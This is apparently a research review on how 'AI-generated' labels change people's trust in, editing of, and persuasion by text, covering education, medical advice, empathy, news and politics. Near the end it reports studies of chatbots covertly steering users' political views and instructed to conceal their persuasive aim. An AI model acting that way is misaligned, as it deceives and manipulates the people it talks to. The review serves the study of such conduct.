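Older research also suggests that content matters more than the label. Morris and Maes cite a 2008 experiment by Lipnevich and Smith in which college students improved their essays after detailed feedback, whether the label named an instructor or a computer. By contrast, Jacobsen and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kao and Reynolds in which students who believed their feedback came from an automated system did better on timed writing in a second language than those who thought it came from a teacher.

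### Editing a draft with a known author

Writers increasingly start from an AI draft and decide how much of it to change. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (Hazra, Majumder and colleagues, 2026), an experiment posted in November 2025, studied this with 297 people who had a background in computer science. Each edited three abstracts, or short summaries of research papers. Some people received the original abstracts of published papers, and others versions by the AI model GPT-4o. Half of each group knew the source. Participants could earn a $15 bonus if at least two of three reviewers, who did not know who had written the draft, accepted their edited abstract.

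The researchers measured editing by counting the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the draft into the final version.

| Draft | Average edits, source not given | Average edits, source given | Accepted, source not given | Accepted, source given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 310 | 248 | 73.0% | 73.6% |
| AI-written | 245 | 211 | 70.6% | 77.3% |

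People made fewer changes to human drafts when they knew that a person had written them (p = 0.045). Hazra and colleagues suggest that editors become more restrained when they know they are changing another person's work. People also made fewer changes to AI drafts when they knew that an AI had written them, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.176). In their conclusion, Hazra and colleagues mention more extensive editing of AI drafts under disclosure, but their averages show the opposite.

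The effect of naming the source may not differ between human and AI drafts. Naming it reduced editing by 62 characters for human drafts and 35 for AI drafts, a difference of 27 with a standard error of about 40. Even the significant result (p = 0.045) is uncertain, because the test treats three abstracts by the same person as independent. People differ greatly in how heavily they edit, so the true p-value is probably higher.

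Editors also differed in ways that averages don't show. When they did not know the source, people with doctorates edited AI drafts more heavily than human ones, while people with less education edited human drafts more heavily. Knowing that a draft was AI-written reduced editing among people willing to use AI for writing, but made little difference among those who were unwilling.

Less editing did not clearly harm the result. Reviewers accepted slightly more of the AI drafts when the editor knew the source, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.081). So the number of changes is a poor measure of how well someone used a draft.

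An AI label can also discourage people from correcting mistakes. The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers* describes an experiment in which 1,300 teachers reviewed student work with deliberately wrong grades, attributed to either an AI or another teacher. The unfairness to students was 22% larger under the AI label when the grade was too harsh, but the label made no significant difference when the grade was too generous.

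### Does AI feedback help students as much as human feedback?

Schools also need to know whether students learn as much from AI feedback as from human feedback. *How does artificial intelligence compare to human feedback?* (Kaliisa, Misiejuk and colleagues, 2025) combined 41 studies covering 4,813 students. It reports results in Hedges' g, a version of Cohen's d adjusted for small samples, where positive values favour AI.

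| Outcome | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Performance after feedback | 0.25 | −0.11 to 0.60 |
| Improvement from before to after | 0.36 | −0.37 to 1.10 |
| Students' ratings of the feedback | −0.20 | −0.67 to 0.27 |

On average, students performed slightly better with AI feedback and rated it slightly lower, but the differences were not statistically significant. Kaliisa and colleagues warn that this does not prove the two kinds of feedback are equally good. The results varied so much that a new study of performance could plausibly find anything from a large advantage for humans (−0.87) to a very large advantage for AI (1.37).

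These averages do not measure the effect of a label, because in most of the studies the AI and the human wrote different feedback, often at different speeds. If students learned equally well from both, the label could have had no effect, or it could have reduced their effort while better feedback from the AI made up for the loss.

The evidence is also old for a fast-moving technology. Kaliisa and colleagues searched for studies in January 2024, and only five of the 41 used generative AI such as ChatGPT. Twenty used rule-based programs, which mostly correct grammar and style. Students' ratings of AI feedback relative to human feedback rose by about 0.09 a year, but performance showed no such trend.

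More recent comparisons remain mixed. In *Assessing student perceptions and use of instructor versus AI-generated feedback* (2024), programming students improved their scores more after feedback from an instructor than from an AI. In *Artificial intelligence and feedback in university education*, Grion, Doria and colleagues (2026) compared feedback from two AI models and a teacher among 238 students and found no significant difference in how much the students' projects improved.

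## Does the label matter more when advice concerns health or feelings?

Many of the students who preferred a teacher's feedback complained that AI did not know them as people. Patients raise a similar objection to medical AI. Researchers have offered two reasons why an AI label might make people discount advice more when it concerns health or feelings. People may fear that a machine will treat them as a standard case and miss whatever is unusual about them. They may also believe that empathy requires a mind that cares, so sympathetic words from a machine are worth less.

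In experiments, an AI label on medical advice or a comforting reply typically lowers ratings by 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations compared with a human label. It is less clear that this drop is larger than for advice on other subjects. The meta-analysis by Zehnle and colleagues found an average aversion to AI of 0.27 across all topics when the alternative was a human expert, which falls within that range. None of the experiments described here compared medical or emotional advice with advice on other subjects under the same labels.

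### The fear of being treated as a standard case

Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019), in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, called this fear "uniqueness neglect". When asked about care such as skin cancer screening or heart surgery, people were less likely to use an automated provider than a human one. They would also pay more to switch from an automated provider to an equally good human than to switch the other way.

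Five of the experiments examined why people resisted the AI's care. Resistance was stronger among people who saw themselves as more unusual, and it was statistically accounted for by uniqueness neglect, the concern that AI would overlook what was different about them. Both results are correlations. Longoni and colleagues got better evidence from three experiments in which they changed the situation. Resistance disappeared when they described the AI's care as personalised, when the care was for someone else, and when the AI only supported a human's decision. The first two results are what we would expect if people feared being treated as a standard case. The third has other possible explanations, since a doctor in charge can also catch ordinary mistakes.

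In *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge later proposed another cause. People find an algorithm's decisions hard to understand, and they overestimate how well they understand a doctor's. This could make people wary of AI even when nothing about their case is unusual.

People who prefer a human will still choose a machine if it is better. In three of Longoni's experiments, participants compared two medical providers on a 7-point scale, where 4 meant no preference and higher scores favoured the second provider. The first was always human, and the second was either a human or a computer. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, pointed out that average scores ranged from 4.64 to 5.97 when the second provider was a computer with the better record. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge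 (2020) replied in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute* that they had claimed only that people favoured a better computer less strongly than an equally superior human, not that people always reject AI.

In another experiment, people chose among providers that differed in type, accuracy and price. Whether the provider was human mattered most, with accuracy a close second. But accuracy ranged only from 81% to 87%, and a wider range would probably have made it matter more. Preferences also varied greatly from person to person: on the researchers' scale, the automated provider lost 30 points on average, with a standard deviation of 52. If these preferences followed a bell curve, more than a quarter of participants would have preferred the automated provider, other things being equal.

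### Identical medical advice under three labels

Longoni's participants mostly judged descriptions of providers. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) labelled the advice itself. Their 2,280 participants read four short exchanges between a patient and an online adviser, about colonoscopy, agoraphobia, acid reflux and giving up smoking. ChatGPT 3.5 had drafted the answers and a physician had edited them. The label named a doctor, an AI or both as the source.

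In the first experiment, people rated the advice less empathetic (d = 0.27) and less reliable (d = 0.28) under the AI label than under the doctor label, but equally easy to understand. Reliability ratings fell about as much as empathy ratings, which suggests that doubts about whether a machine cares only partly explain the effect.

The second experiment, which used a sample representative of the British population by age, gender and ethnicity, found the same pattern. People were also less willing to follow the advice when it carried the AI label, by at least 0.31 standard deviations.

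Advice labelled as coming from both an AI and a doctor scored about as low as advice labelled as AI alone, although Longoni and colleagues had found no resistance when AI supported a human's decision. The wording may explain the difference. In the second experiment, the combined source was "an AI-supported chatbot, revised and supplemented by a licensed medical doctor", which gives the AI the leading role. Reis and colleagues cite another study in which people trusted the combination more when assured that humans would make the decisions.

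The experiments had no unlabelled condition, so some of the gap may be a bonus for doctors and their qualifications.

In the second experiment, Reis and colleagues also let participants save a link to the service that had supposedly produced the advice. About 19% saved it with the doctor label and with the AI label, and 23% with the combined label, but these differences were not reliable. This was the only behaviour they measured, and it is a weak test of trust because saving a link takes almost no effort, and someone may want to try a medical chatbot without intending to follow its advice. The measure of willingness to follow the advice is also limited, because participants were imagining themselves as someone else.

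### Trust in inaccurate medical answers

Giving less weight to AI advice protects people when the advice is wrong, and readers often can't tell when it is. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 questions and doctors' answers from HealthTap, an online health platform, and generated new answers with GPT-3, an early AI model. (They published the research in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*.) One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no and that the usual treatment is a drainage tube, but the answer generated by GPT-3 was that the surgery might help.

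Four physicians rated the accuracy of GPT-3's answers, and the researchers classed 44% of the answers as low in accuracy. In one experiment, 96 people then rated a mixture of answers without knowing who had written them. All the ratings below except the first use a scale from 1 to 5.

| | Doctors' answers | AI answers, high accuracy | AI answers, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
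| Trustworthiness | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Completeness and satisfaction | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Tendency to follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

People rated the low-accuracy answers at least as highly as the doctors' answers and only slightly below the high-accuracy ones. In a separate experiment, people guessed the source correctly only about half the time. Since people saw no labels while rating the answers, these results show that they trusted plausible text, not that they trust advice because an AI wrote it.

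Shekar and colleagues tested labels on another 100 people, who saw the answers attributed to a doctor, an AI or a doctor assisted by AI. The labels had little effect overall. People found high-accuracy AI answers more trustworthy under the doctor label than under the AI label (p = 0.013), but with only about 33 people for each label and many comparisons, that difference could be due to chance. The label made no reliable difference to trust in low-accuracy answers, so the experiment provides no evidence that an AI label makes people warier of them.

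The AI answers may also have been better than their classification suggests. An answer could be classed as low in accuracy because most of the physicians had marked it "maybe". The physicians also knew an AI had written the answers. Other physicians who rated the AI's and the doctors' answers without knowing the source found no significant difference in accuracy, while those who knew the source rated the AI's answers much lower. The label may therefore have led the physicians to underrate some sound answers, which would exaggerate how often the public trusted bad ones.

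### How accurate is medical AI now?

GPT-3 is a poor guide to current systems. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes MAI-DxO, a system of several AI agents that work like a panel of doctors, asking questions, ordering tests and debating the diagnosis. On very hard simulated cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it was right 80% of the time, compared with 47% for the physicians.

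The physicians' scores on the hard cases understate what a hospital can do. A Korean news report, 박's *의사보다 낫네* (2026), relays the objection that specialists or teams of doctors would normally handle such cases. The emergency cases are a fairer comparison for a generalist.

If that gap held in practice, discounting every AI diagnosis would do harm. At the accuracy rates for the emergency cases, if an AI label led ten in every hundred patients to follow a generalist's diagnosis instead of the system's, about three more patients in every hundred would act on a wrong diagnosis.

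But simulated cases can't show how many patients would follow the advice, because no patient received a diagnosis or decided what to do about it. The simulation also didn't establish whether patients would recover better, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Real patients may leave out a symptom or misunderstand a question. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) warn in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* that near-perfect scores on medical licensing exams do not necessarily carry over to real use. Microsoft is working with a Boston hospital on a study of real patients.

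Longoni's participants favoured the computer when they could see that it had the better record. Showing patients a system's measured accuracy might therefore reduce misplaced distrust, at least if the measurements reflect ordinary use.

### Does empathy need a mind that cares?

A diagnosis can be right no matter who makes it, but comfort may depend on believing that someone cares. Psychologists often divide empathy into three parts: recognising what a person feels (cognitive empathy), sharing the feeling (emotional empathy) and wanting to help (motivational empathy). People might accept that a machine can recognise sadness but doubt that it can feel sad or care. If so, an AI label should weaken replies most when they express shared feeling or concern.

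Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) ran nine studies with 6,282 people for *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*. Participants described their own emotional situations and received replies labelled as coming from a person or an AI, although an AI had written all of them. They rated the replies labelled human as more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. The effect came mainly from replies that emphasised shared feeling and care. Participants who suspected that their human partner had used AI also rated the reply lower, though this suspicion was not randomly assigned.

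In the first study, the label changed overall empathy ratings by d = 0.34. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al.*, repeated the study with a newer AI model and 272 people and found d = 0.47. The gap for cognitive empathy was smaller than for the other two kinds and was not statistically significant (p = 0.078).

These results support the idea that people want sympathy to come from a mind, but they do not establish it. People may instead value the time another person gave up to write to them. Researchers could test these explanations separately by varying what participants believe about the writer's effort and concern while keeping the writer human.

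An AI label can cancel the benefit of a better reply. In a 2024 experiment by Yin and colleagues, people described a complex situation they were facing and received a reply from the chatbot Bing Chat or a person, with a true or false label. The AI's replies made them feel more heard, but people rated replies lower when they were labeled as AI. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* reports that with true labels, people felt equally heard by the AI and by other people.

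### Relationship advice with author and label crossed

In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) used a similar design for advice to a friend facing a breakup. From an earlier study, they took the 50 texts by people and the 50 by GPT-4 that readers had thought most likely to be human. In the first experiment, 641 people each rated five texts, which were all labelled as human, all labelled as AI, or all unlabelled. The table shows average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

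| Rating | True author | Labelled "human" | No label | Labelled "AI" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | Human | 3.64 | 3.60 | 3.52 |
| Overall quality | AI | 4.13 | 4.08 | 3.91 |
| Emotional empathy | Human | 3.46 | 3.47 | 3.31 |
| Emotional empathy | AI | 3.34 | 3.30 | 3.23 |

In the study by Festor and colleagues, the true author mattered more than the label. People rated the AI's advice higher than human advice for quality (d = 0.41), cognitive empathy (d = 0.50) and motivational empathy (d = 0.34), but not for emotional empathy. The label had no significant effect on any measure at the study's strict threshold of 0.01. Even with true labels, the AI's advice scored higher for quality (3.91 versus 3.64).

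The unlabelled ratings are closer to the human-label ratings than to the AI-label ratings, and the same is true for cognitive and motivational empathy. This looks more like a penalty for the AI label than the human favouritism that Zhang and Gosline reported for advertising copy. But the label effects were small and unreliable. Readers without a label may also have assumed a human author, because the texts had been chosen for sounding human.

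Many participants also seem to have missed the label. Festor and colleagues excluded 288 of the original 931 people for misremembering their instructions. The exclusions left 268 people in the AI-label group and 155 in the unlabelled group, so the groups may no longer have been comparable.

The second experiment repeated the label on every page, added an icon and dropped the unlabelled condition. Among the 500 people analysed, the AI label lowered ratings of quality (d = 0.26) and emotional empathy (d = 0.21). The effects on cognitive empathy (p = 0.04) and motivational empathy (p = 0.012) were not significant at the strict threshold but would have been at the usual 0.05. The AI's writing again had a larger effect than the label (d = 0.53 for quality and 0.68 for cognitive empathy).

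The second experiment by Festor and colleagues gives only limited support to their claim that their results challenge earlier findings of bias against AI. When the label was hard to miss, its effect on quality was not far below the 0.34 that Rubin and colleagues found for empathy. The effect may be somewhat smaller because Festor's participants were judging advice meant for someone else, while Rubin's were reading replies to their own troubles.

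### Better ratings for AI, but a preference for people

People experienced in giving advice also rate AI advice highly when its source is hidden. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took 50 requests for help from a Reddit forum on self-discipline. Raters compared the top-voted comment on each request with another highly ranked comment and replies by GPT-4o and GPT-5. The raters included teachers, fitness coaches and counsellors, whom the researchers call "experts", though they acknowledge the term may not strictly apply.

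The raters ranked both models' replies above the top-voted comments for overall effectiveness, and by a wider margin for long-term benefit. GPT-4o beat the newer GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy, the tendency to please rather than give objective guidance. Hiding the labels did not fully hide the source, because raters recognised the models' replies as AI more readily, but they still preferred those replies. But the experiment was about practical advice on self-discipline, and the raters were not the people who had asked for help.

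People may nevertheless choose a person when they want sympathy. In the first experiment in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), 152 people imagined themselves in 20 painful situations, such as a father's sudden death. For each situation, they chose whether to read a reply by a human or an AI, and the labels were always true. They chose the human 57% of the time, but rated the AI's replies 0.89 points higher on a 7-point scale.

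A second experiment gave similar results. In a third, the human replies came from trained crisis responders and others whose replies had earned high ratings for empathy. Participants chose the human 62% of the time, and the AI's advantage in ratings shrank to about 0.2 points. A fourth experiment used participants' own experiences. Wenger and colleagues report the same overall pattern across all four.

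Participants in the first two experiments also thought the AI had put more effort into its replies than the humans had. By contrast, readers in Todasco and Cesare's experiment assumed an AI had spent far less time on a story than a human would. People may judge effort partly by how attentive a reply seems, and in the first two experiments undergraduate research assistants wrote the human replies while working through a list of imaginary situations.

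The ratings do not isolate the effect of the label, because the replies differed and people rated only those they had chosen to read. Someone who picked the AI for a particular situation may have expected to like its reply. Despite the overall preference for humans, a quarter of participants in the first experiment chose the AI more often than the human.

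## Do AI labels make news and political messages less believed or less persuasive?

An AI label makes people slightly less likely to believe a news item. In most experiments, it has had no reliable effect on how much a political message changes their opinions. Belief and persuasion are separate outcomes. A reader can doubt the figures in an article about a new tax and still support the tax more after reading it, or believe the whole article and keep the same opinion. Researchers usually measure belief by asking people how accurate a text seems. They measure persuasion by asking people how much they support a policy before and after reading about it.

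### True and false headlines

*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) tested labels on news headlines in two experiments with 4,976 people. In the first, run in 2023, Americans saw 16 headlines laid out like Facebook posts. Half the stories were true, taken from mainstream news sites, and half were false, taken from fact-checking sites. Each participant saw some headlines in their original wording and others rewritten by ChatGPT. Half the participants rated how accurate the headlines were, from 1 to 6, and the other half rated how likely they would be to share them.

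One group saw no labels. A second group saw the label "Generated by Artificial Intelligence" on every AI-written headline and rated those headlines 0.21 points less accurate than the first group did. A third group also saw the label on some human-written headlines, which lowered those headlines' accuracy ratings by about as much. The drop was similar for true and false headlines. For comparison, people who saw no labels rated true headlines 1.32 points more accurate than false ones. The label therefore made people slightly more sceptical of headlines that carried it, but did not help them tell true headlines from false ones.

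Without labels, people rated ChatGPT's versions 0.23 points more accurate than the originals, so the label roughly cancelled that advantage.

Another group saw the false headlines labelled as false, which lowered ratings by 0.56 points. Altay and Gilardi report an effect of 2.66 percentage points for the AI label and 9.33 for the "false" label, more than three times as large. (They seem to have divided by six, although a scale from 1 to 6 spans only five points. If so, both figures should be a fifth larger, but their ratio is unaffected.) If a platform knows a story is false, labelling it as false is much more effective than labelling it as AI-written.

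The evidence on sharing is weaker. For AI-written headlines, the label lowered willingness to share by 0.12 points in the first experiment and 0.10 in the second, but neither drop was statistically significant. Sharing ratings had little room to fall because most people were unwilling to share any of the headlines.

Labelling some headlines could also make unlabelled ones look more trustworthy, which would be a problem if a platform missed many AI-written falsehoods. Altay and Gilardi found no sign of this effect in either experiment, and seeing AI labels didn't reduce people's general trust in the news.

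### What readers think "AI-generated" means

The second experiment, with about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain, examined why the label lowers belief. Some participants saw AI labels with no explanation, as they would on most social media. Others first read one of three definitions of "AI-generated":

- A journalist chose the topic and wrote the article, and AI improved its clarity and style.
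- A journalist chose the topic, and AI wrote a first draft from the journalist's sources.
- AI chose the topic and wrote the whole article.

The label lowered ratings by 0.10 points compared with unlabelled headlines when it had no definition, and by 0.08 points when it had the third definition, which said that AI had done everything. It had no reliable effect with either of the first two definitions. Since people responded similarly to the undefined label and the third definition, Altay and Gilardi conclude that readers assume full automation, with no human supervision.

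Participants' answers support only part of that conclusion. When asked what the label usually means, they agreed most strongly that AI had written the whole article (5.11 on a 7-point scale). But they tended to disagree that AI had chosen the topic (3.29, where 4 is neutral), and they weren't asked whether an editor had checked the text. They seem to have assumed that AI wrote every word, but they may still have thought a human was involved.

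The first two definitions also mentioned a journalist, which may have reassured people however much of the work they thought AI had done. Listing sources may also reassure readers. In an earlier experiment by Toff and Simon, which Altay and Gilardi cite, an AI label made full news articles seem less trustworthy, but the effect was much smaller when readers could see a list of the sources the AI had used.

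### Can a label make false claims more believable?

More worryingly, an experiment in China in spring 2024 found that AI labels made accurate posts less credible and false posts more credible. The 433 participants rated eight posts about food safety and disease, which ChatGPT had written in the style of the social network Weibo. Four were accurate and four repeated known rumours. Each post appeared at random with or without a red warning that AI had generated it. On a 5-point scale, the warning lowered the credibility of accurate posts by 0.21 points. The published coefficients imply that it raised the credibility of false posts by about 0.7 points, several times more than most label effects on news.

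If this result were general, AI labels would make misinformation more believable. One proposed explanation is that people see machines as objective, but that would also raise the credibility of accurate posts. Another possibility is that the warning made people less sure of their own judgment. The researchers had chosen accurate posts that scored high in a pretest and false ones that scored low, so greater uncertainty would pull both sets of ratings towards the middle of the scale, though it wouldn't explain why ratings of the false posts moved so much further.

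We have little reason to expect the same pattern elsewhere. Altay and Gilardi also tested true and false items under the same label, with more stories and more people, and found that both lost credibility. The experiments differed in country, subject and wording, any of which could explain the conflicting results. The Chinese experiment used only four false posts, so its result could also depend on something peculiar to them.

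A 2026 evidence synthesis by the International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific consortium, likewise found that results vary widely. The synthesis combined 60 effects from 24 publications with 33,801 participants, according to the Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report*. On average, labels modestly reduced the credibility of AI-generated misinformation, but the panel advises against relying on them alone. Giving people brief corrective information beforehand, such as a reminder that AI systems make errors, worked more consistently. *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods* (Valenzuela and Herasimenka, 2026), written by two researchers who work with the panel, reports that this lowered the credibility of misinformation by 0.17 to 0.43 standard deviations.

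The synthesis doesn't establish how well AI labels work on text. It also covers images and video, and Valenzuela and Herasimenka say its labels flag content as either AI-generated or potentially misleading. Altay and Gilardi's results suggest that the two kinds of label differ greatly in strength, so an average across them may not be accurate for either. The synthesis also concerns misinformation, so it doesn't measure how much credibility accurate AI-written text loses.

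### Lower belief, unchanged support

The clearest case of a label affecting belief and policy support differently comes from Britain. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, surveyed 3,861 adults in mid-2024. Their panel recruited its members from randomly selected addresses, so the results represent the whole population better than those of most similar experiments, which use people who signed up to take online surveys.

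All participants read an article about universal basic income, a regular payment people receive whether or not they work. The article looked like a page from the BBC News website. For half the participants, it ended with an "AI" icon and a statement that ChatGPT had generated the article. The table shows how the label changed their answers.

| Question | Scale | Change with AI label | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
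| How accurate is the information? | 5-point | −0.163 | below 0.001 |
| How interested are you in learning more? | 4-point | −0.096 | below 0.01 |
| How likely are you to support the policy? | 5-point | −0.022 | 0.616 |
| How concerned are you about online misinformation? | 5-point | −0.014 | 0.742 |

Perceived accuracy fell by 4.1% of the scale's range, about the same as in Altay and Gilardi's first experiment (4.2%). Support for the policy hardly changed. The p-value for that change implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.11 to 0.06, so the data are hard to reconcile with a fall in support as large as the fall in perceived accuracy.

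This is limited evidence about persuasion. Wang and colleagues asked about support only after people had read the article, and they had no comparison group that read nothing about basic income, so the results don't show whether the article changed anyone's mind. If it didn't, the label had no persuasive effect to reduce. The label also came at the end, when readers may already have formed an opinion of the policy.

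Another result suggests that unfamiliarity with AI caused part of the fall in perceived accuracy. Before reading the article, half the participants read a short passage explaining what generative AI is and how news media use it. Wang and colleagues expected the passage to make the label more damaging, but their estimates imply that the label lowered perceived accuracy by about 0.24 points without the passage and 0.08 with it. At the time, 53% of those asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI, or weren't sure, so the penalty may have shrunk since.

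### How much persuasion could a label remove?

Gallegos and colleagues dealt with the missing comparison by measuring 1,601 Americans' support for a policy before and after they read a message about it. Each message argued for one position in about 100 words, for example that social media platforms should be liable for harmful posts. The researchers chose issues on which few people have firm views, so that the messages had a good chance of persuading readers. GPT-4o wrote the messages, citing evidence and quoting an expert, and the researchers corrected factual errors.

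The messages moved support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The next table gives the averages under each label, also on 0-to-100 scales.

| Label | Rise in support | Perceived accuracy | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert AI model | 9.44 | 63.5 | 43.9 |
| Human policy expert | 10.73 | 64.8 | 45.7 |
| No label | 9.35 | 63.9 | 45.6 |

None of the differences between labels was statistically significant. After adjusting for the issue and people's initial support, Gallegos and colleagues estimated that the AI label reduced persuasion by 1.04 points compared with the human label (95% confidence interval from a loss of 2.89 to a gain of 0.80) and increased it by 0.11 points compared with no label (from a loss of 1.73 to a gain of 1.96).

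These intervals rule out large effects but not modest ones. The AI label could plausibly have removed up to 1.7 of the 9.4 points gained by an unlabelled message, or a little less than a fifth. Compared with the human label, it could have removed up to 2.9 of 10.7 points, or about a quarter. The researchers had planned the sample to detect a difference of three points, so they could easily have missed a difference of one. A difference that small would matter little to any single reader but could matter if millions of people saw a message during a close referendum.

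Among people who believed the labels, the gap between the human and AI labels was 1.82 points (p = 0.063). If this gap is real, it seems to come more from the human expert label helping the message than from the AI label hurting it, because the difference between the AI label and no label was close to zero (−0.09). Zhang and Gosline reported the same pattern for advertising copy.

The label may matter more to older people. Gallegos and colleagues report in their appendix that, among participants above the median age, the AI label reduced persuasion by 3.13 points compared with the human label, a significant difference after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.044). But the AI label had no reliable effect on this group compared with no label (p = 0.314), and a direct test of whether the effect changed with age was not significant (p = 0.073). Participants were 40 on average, so the older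 half included many people in early middle age. The finding needs to be replicated before anyone concludes that labels protect elderly people from being persuaded.

The AI label did not measurably lower perceived accuracy in this experiment either. Ratings were 0.35 points out of 100 lower than with no label, and the 95% interval excludes a fall larger than 2.7 points. Even a fall that large would be smaller than the one Wang and colleagues found, which was 4.1% of the scale. One likely reason is that this label described the AI as an expert trained in American policy, whereas the British label named ChatGPT with no credentials. The messages also quoted named experts, which may have mattered more to readers than who assembled the quotations.

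Of these experiments, only the British one found that a label lowered belief without lowering support. Persuasion could still depend on belief. Suppose a message persuades people in proportion to how accurate they think it is. If a label lowered perceived accuracy from 64 to 60 out of 100, a message that would have moved support by 9.4 points would move it by 8.8. Neither experiment was large enough to detect a difference of 0.6 points reliably. A simple explanation is that labels reduce belief too little to have much effect on persuasion.

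Both surveys took place in mid-2024, when AI models were much weaker and fewer people used them. Opinions of AI could have improved or worsened since then, because people have had more time to find the models useful and to notice fabricated claims in their answers.

### AI models now persuade better than expert humans

Whether labels weaken persuasion matters more now that AI models are so persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several kinds of human persuader in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved agreement on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about a neutral subject.

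| Persuader | Effect on agreement |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online participants | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, had weeks to prepare and could win up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said in their place.

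The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting people give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after a conversation. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to an AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed an AI to human speed and limited its replies to human length, it persuaded people no better than the coached debaters did. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims in a conversation closely predicted how persuasive it was, and inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones.

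An AI label may have so little effect on persuasion partly because people respond to the number of arguments they hear and rarely judge whether each one is true. If so, a slight loss of trust in the source should reduce persuasion only a little. The evidence is indirect because the researchers did not randomly vary the number of claims on its own, and slowing the AI changed several things at once.

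When the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero.

People also encounter much less persuasion in ordinary chatbot use than in these experiments. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment in which a chatbot covertly tried to change people's opinions on universal basic income over eight weeks. This had about a tenth of the effect of a single persuasive conversation of the kind used in survey experiments. The chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten participants never encountered it.

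### Labels in conversations with a chatbot

Until recently, most tests of labels used fixed texts. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested labels in live conversations in July 2026, just before the European Union's rule on telling people they are talking to an AI took effect. They told 1,500 British adults they would hear from a campaign promoting a policy. Each participant then chatted with a version of GPT-5.6 that argued for one of 60 proposals.

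Some participants saw no disclosure. Others saw a card before the conversation and a banner throughout it, both stating that their partner was an AI. A third group also saw a warning that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion and to conceal that aim, and their card quoted those instructions.

| Disclosure | Average rise in support (100-point scale) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
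| AI label, persuasive aim and instructions | 6.3 |

The AI label made almost no difference. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had decided in advance to treat any effect within 3.7 points of zero as too small to matter, and their adjusted estimate was 0.06 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −1.97 to 2.08. This is stronger evidence than a non-significant result alone, because it shows that any effect of the label was small.

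In every group, including the one that saw no label, 98% or 99% of people said afterwards that they had talked to an AI, so the label could hardly have worked by changing who they thought they were talking to. Almost 30% of the unlabelled group remembered seeing a label. The experiment therefore tests whether a disclosure rule weakens an obvious chatbot's arguments, but not whether the same arguments would work better if people thought they came from a human.

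To test whether people find a chatbot less persuasive when they know it is an AI, researchers have to convince some participants that it is a person, and their results conflict. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite a 2025 experiment by Boissin and colleagues in which conversations with an AI model reduced belief in conspiracy theories by similar amounts whether people thought their partner was an AI or a human. But the review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes an experiment by Ballot and colleagues with 554 people, in which a chatbot reduced belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories more when participants thought it was human. The review also describes work by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label made texts correcting health misinformation less persuasive, although strong arguments made up for some of the loss.

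Older evidence suggests a small difference at most. Huang and Wang's 2023 meta-analysis of 121 experiments, which *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* summarises, found that AI and human communicators were equally good at changing attitudes and behaviour, but that AI was less effective at changing what people said they intended to do. The experiments came before today's chatbots. They also compared communicators in many different ways, so they do not isolate the effect of a label.

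Revealing the chatbot's aim, by contrast, cut its persuasive effect roughly in half. The warning's estimated effect on persuasion was negative for all 60 policies. Participants who saw the warning looked harder for flaws in the arguments and rated the conversation as more manipulative. They stayed engaged, writing slightly more messages than the unlabelled group. However, everyone had to complete at least two rounds of conversation, and outside an experiment many people might close the chat as soon as they saw such a warning.

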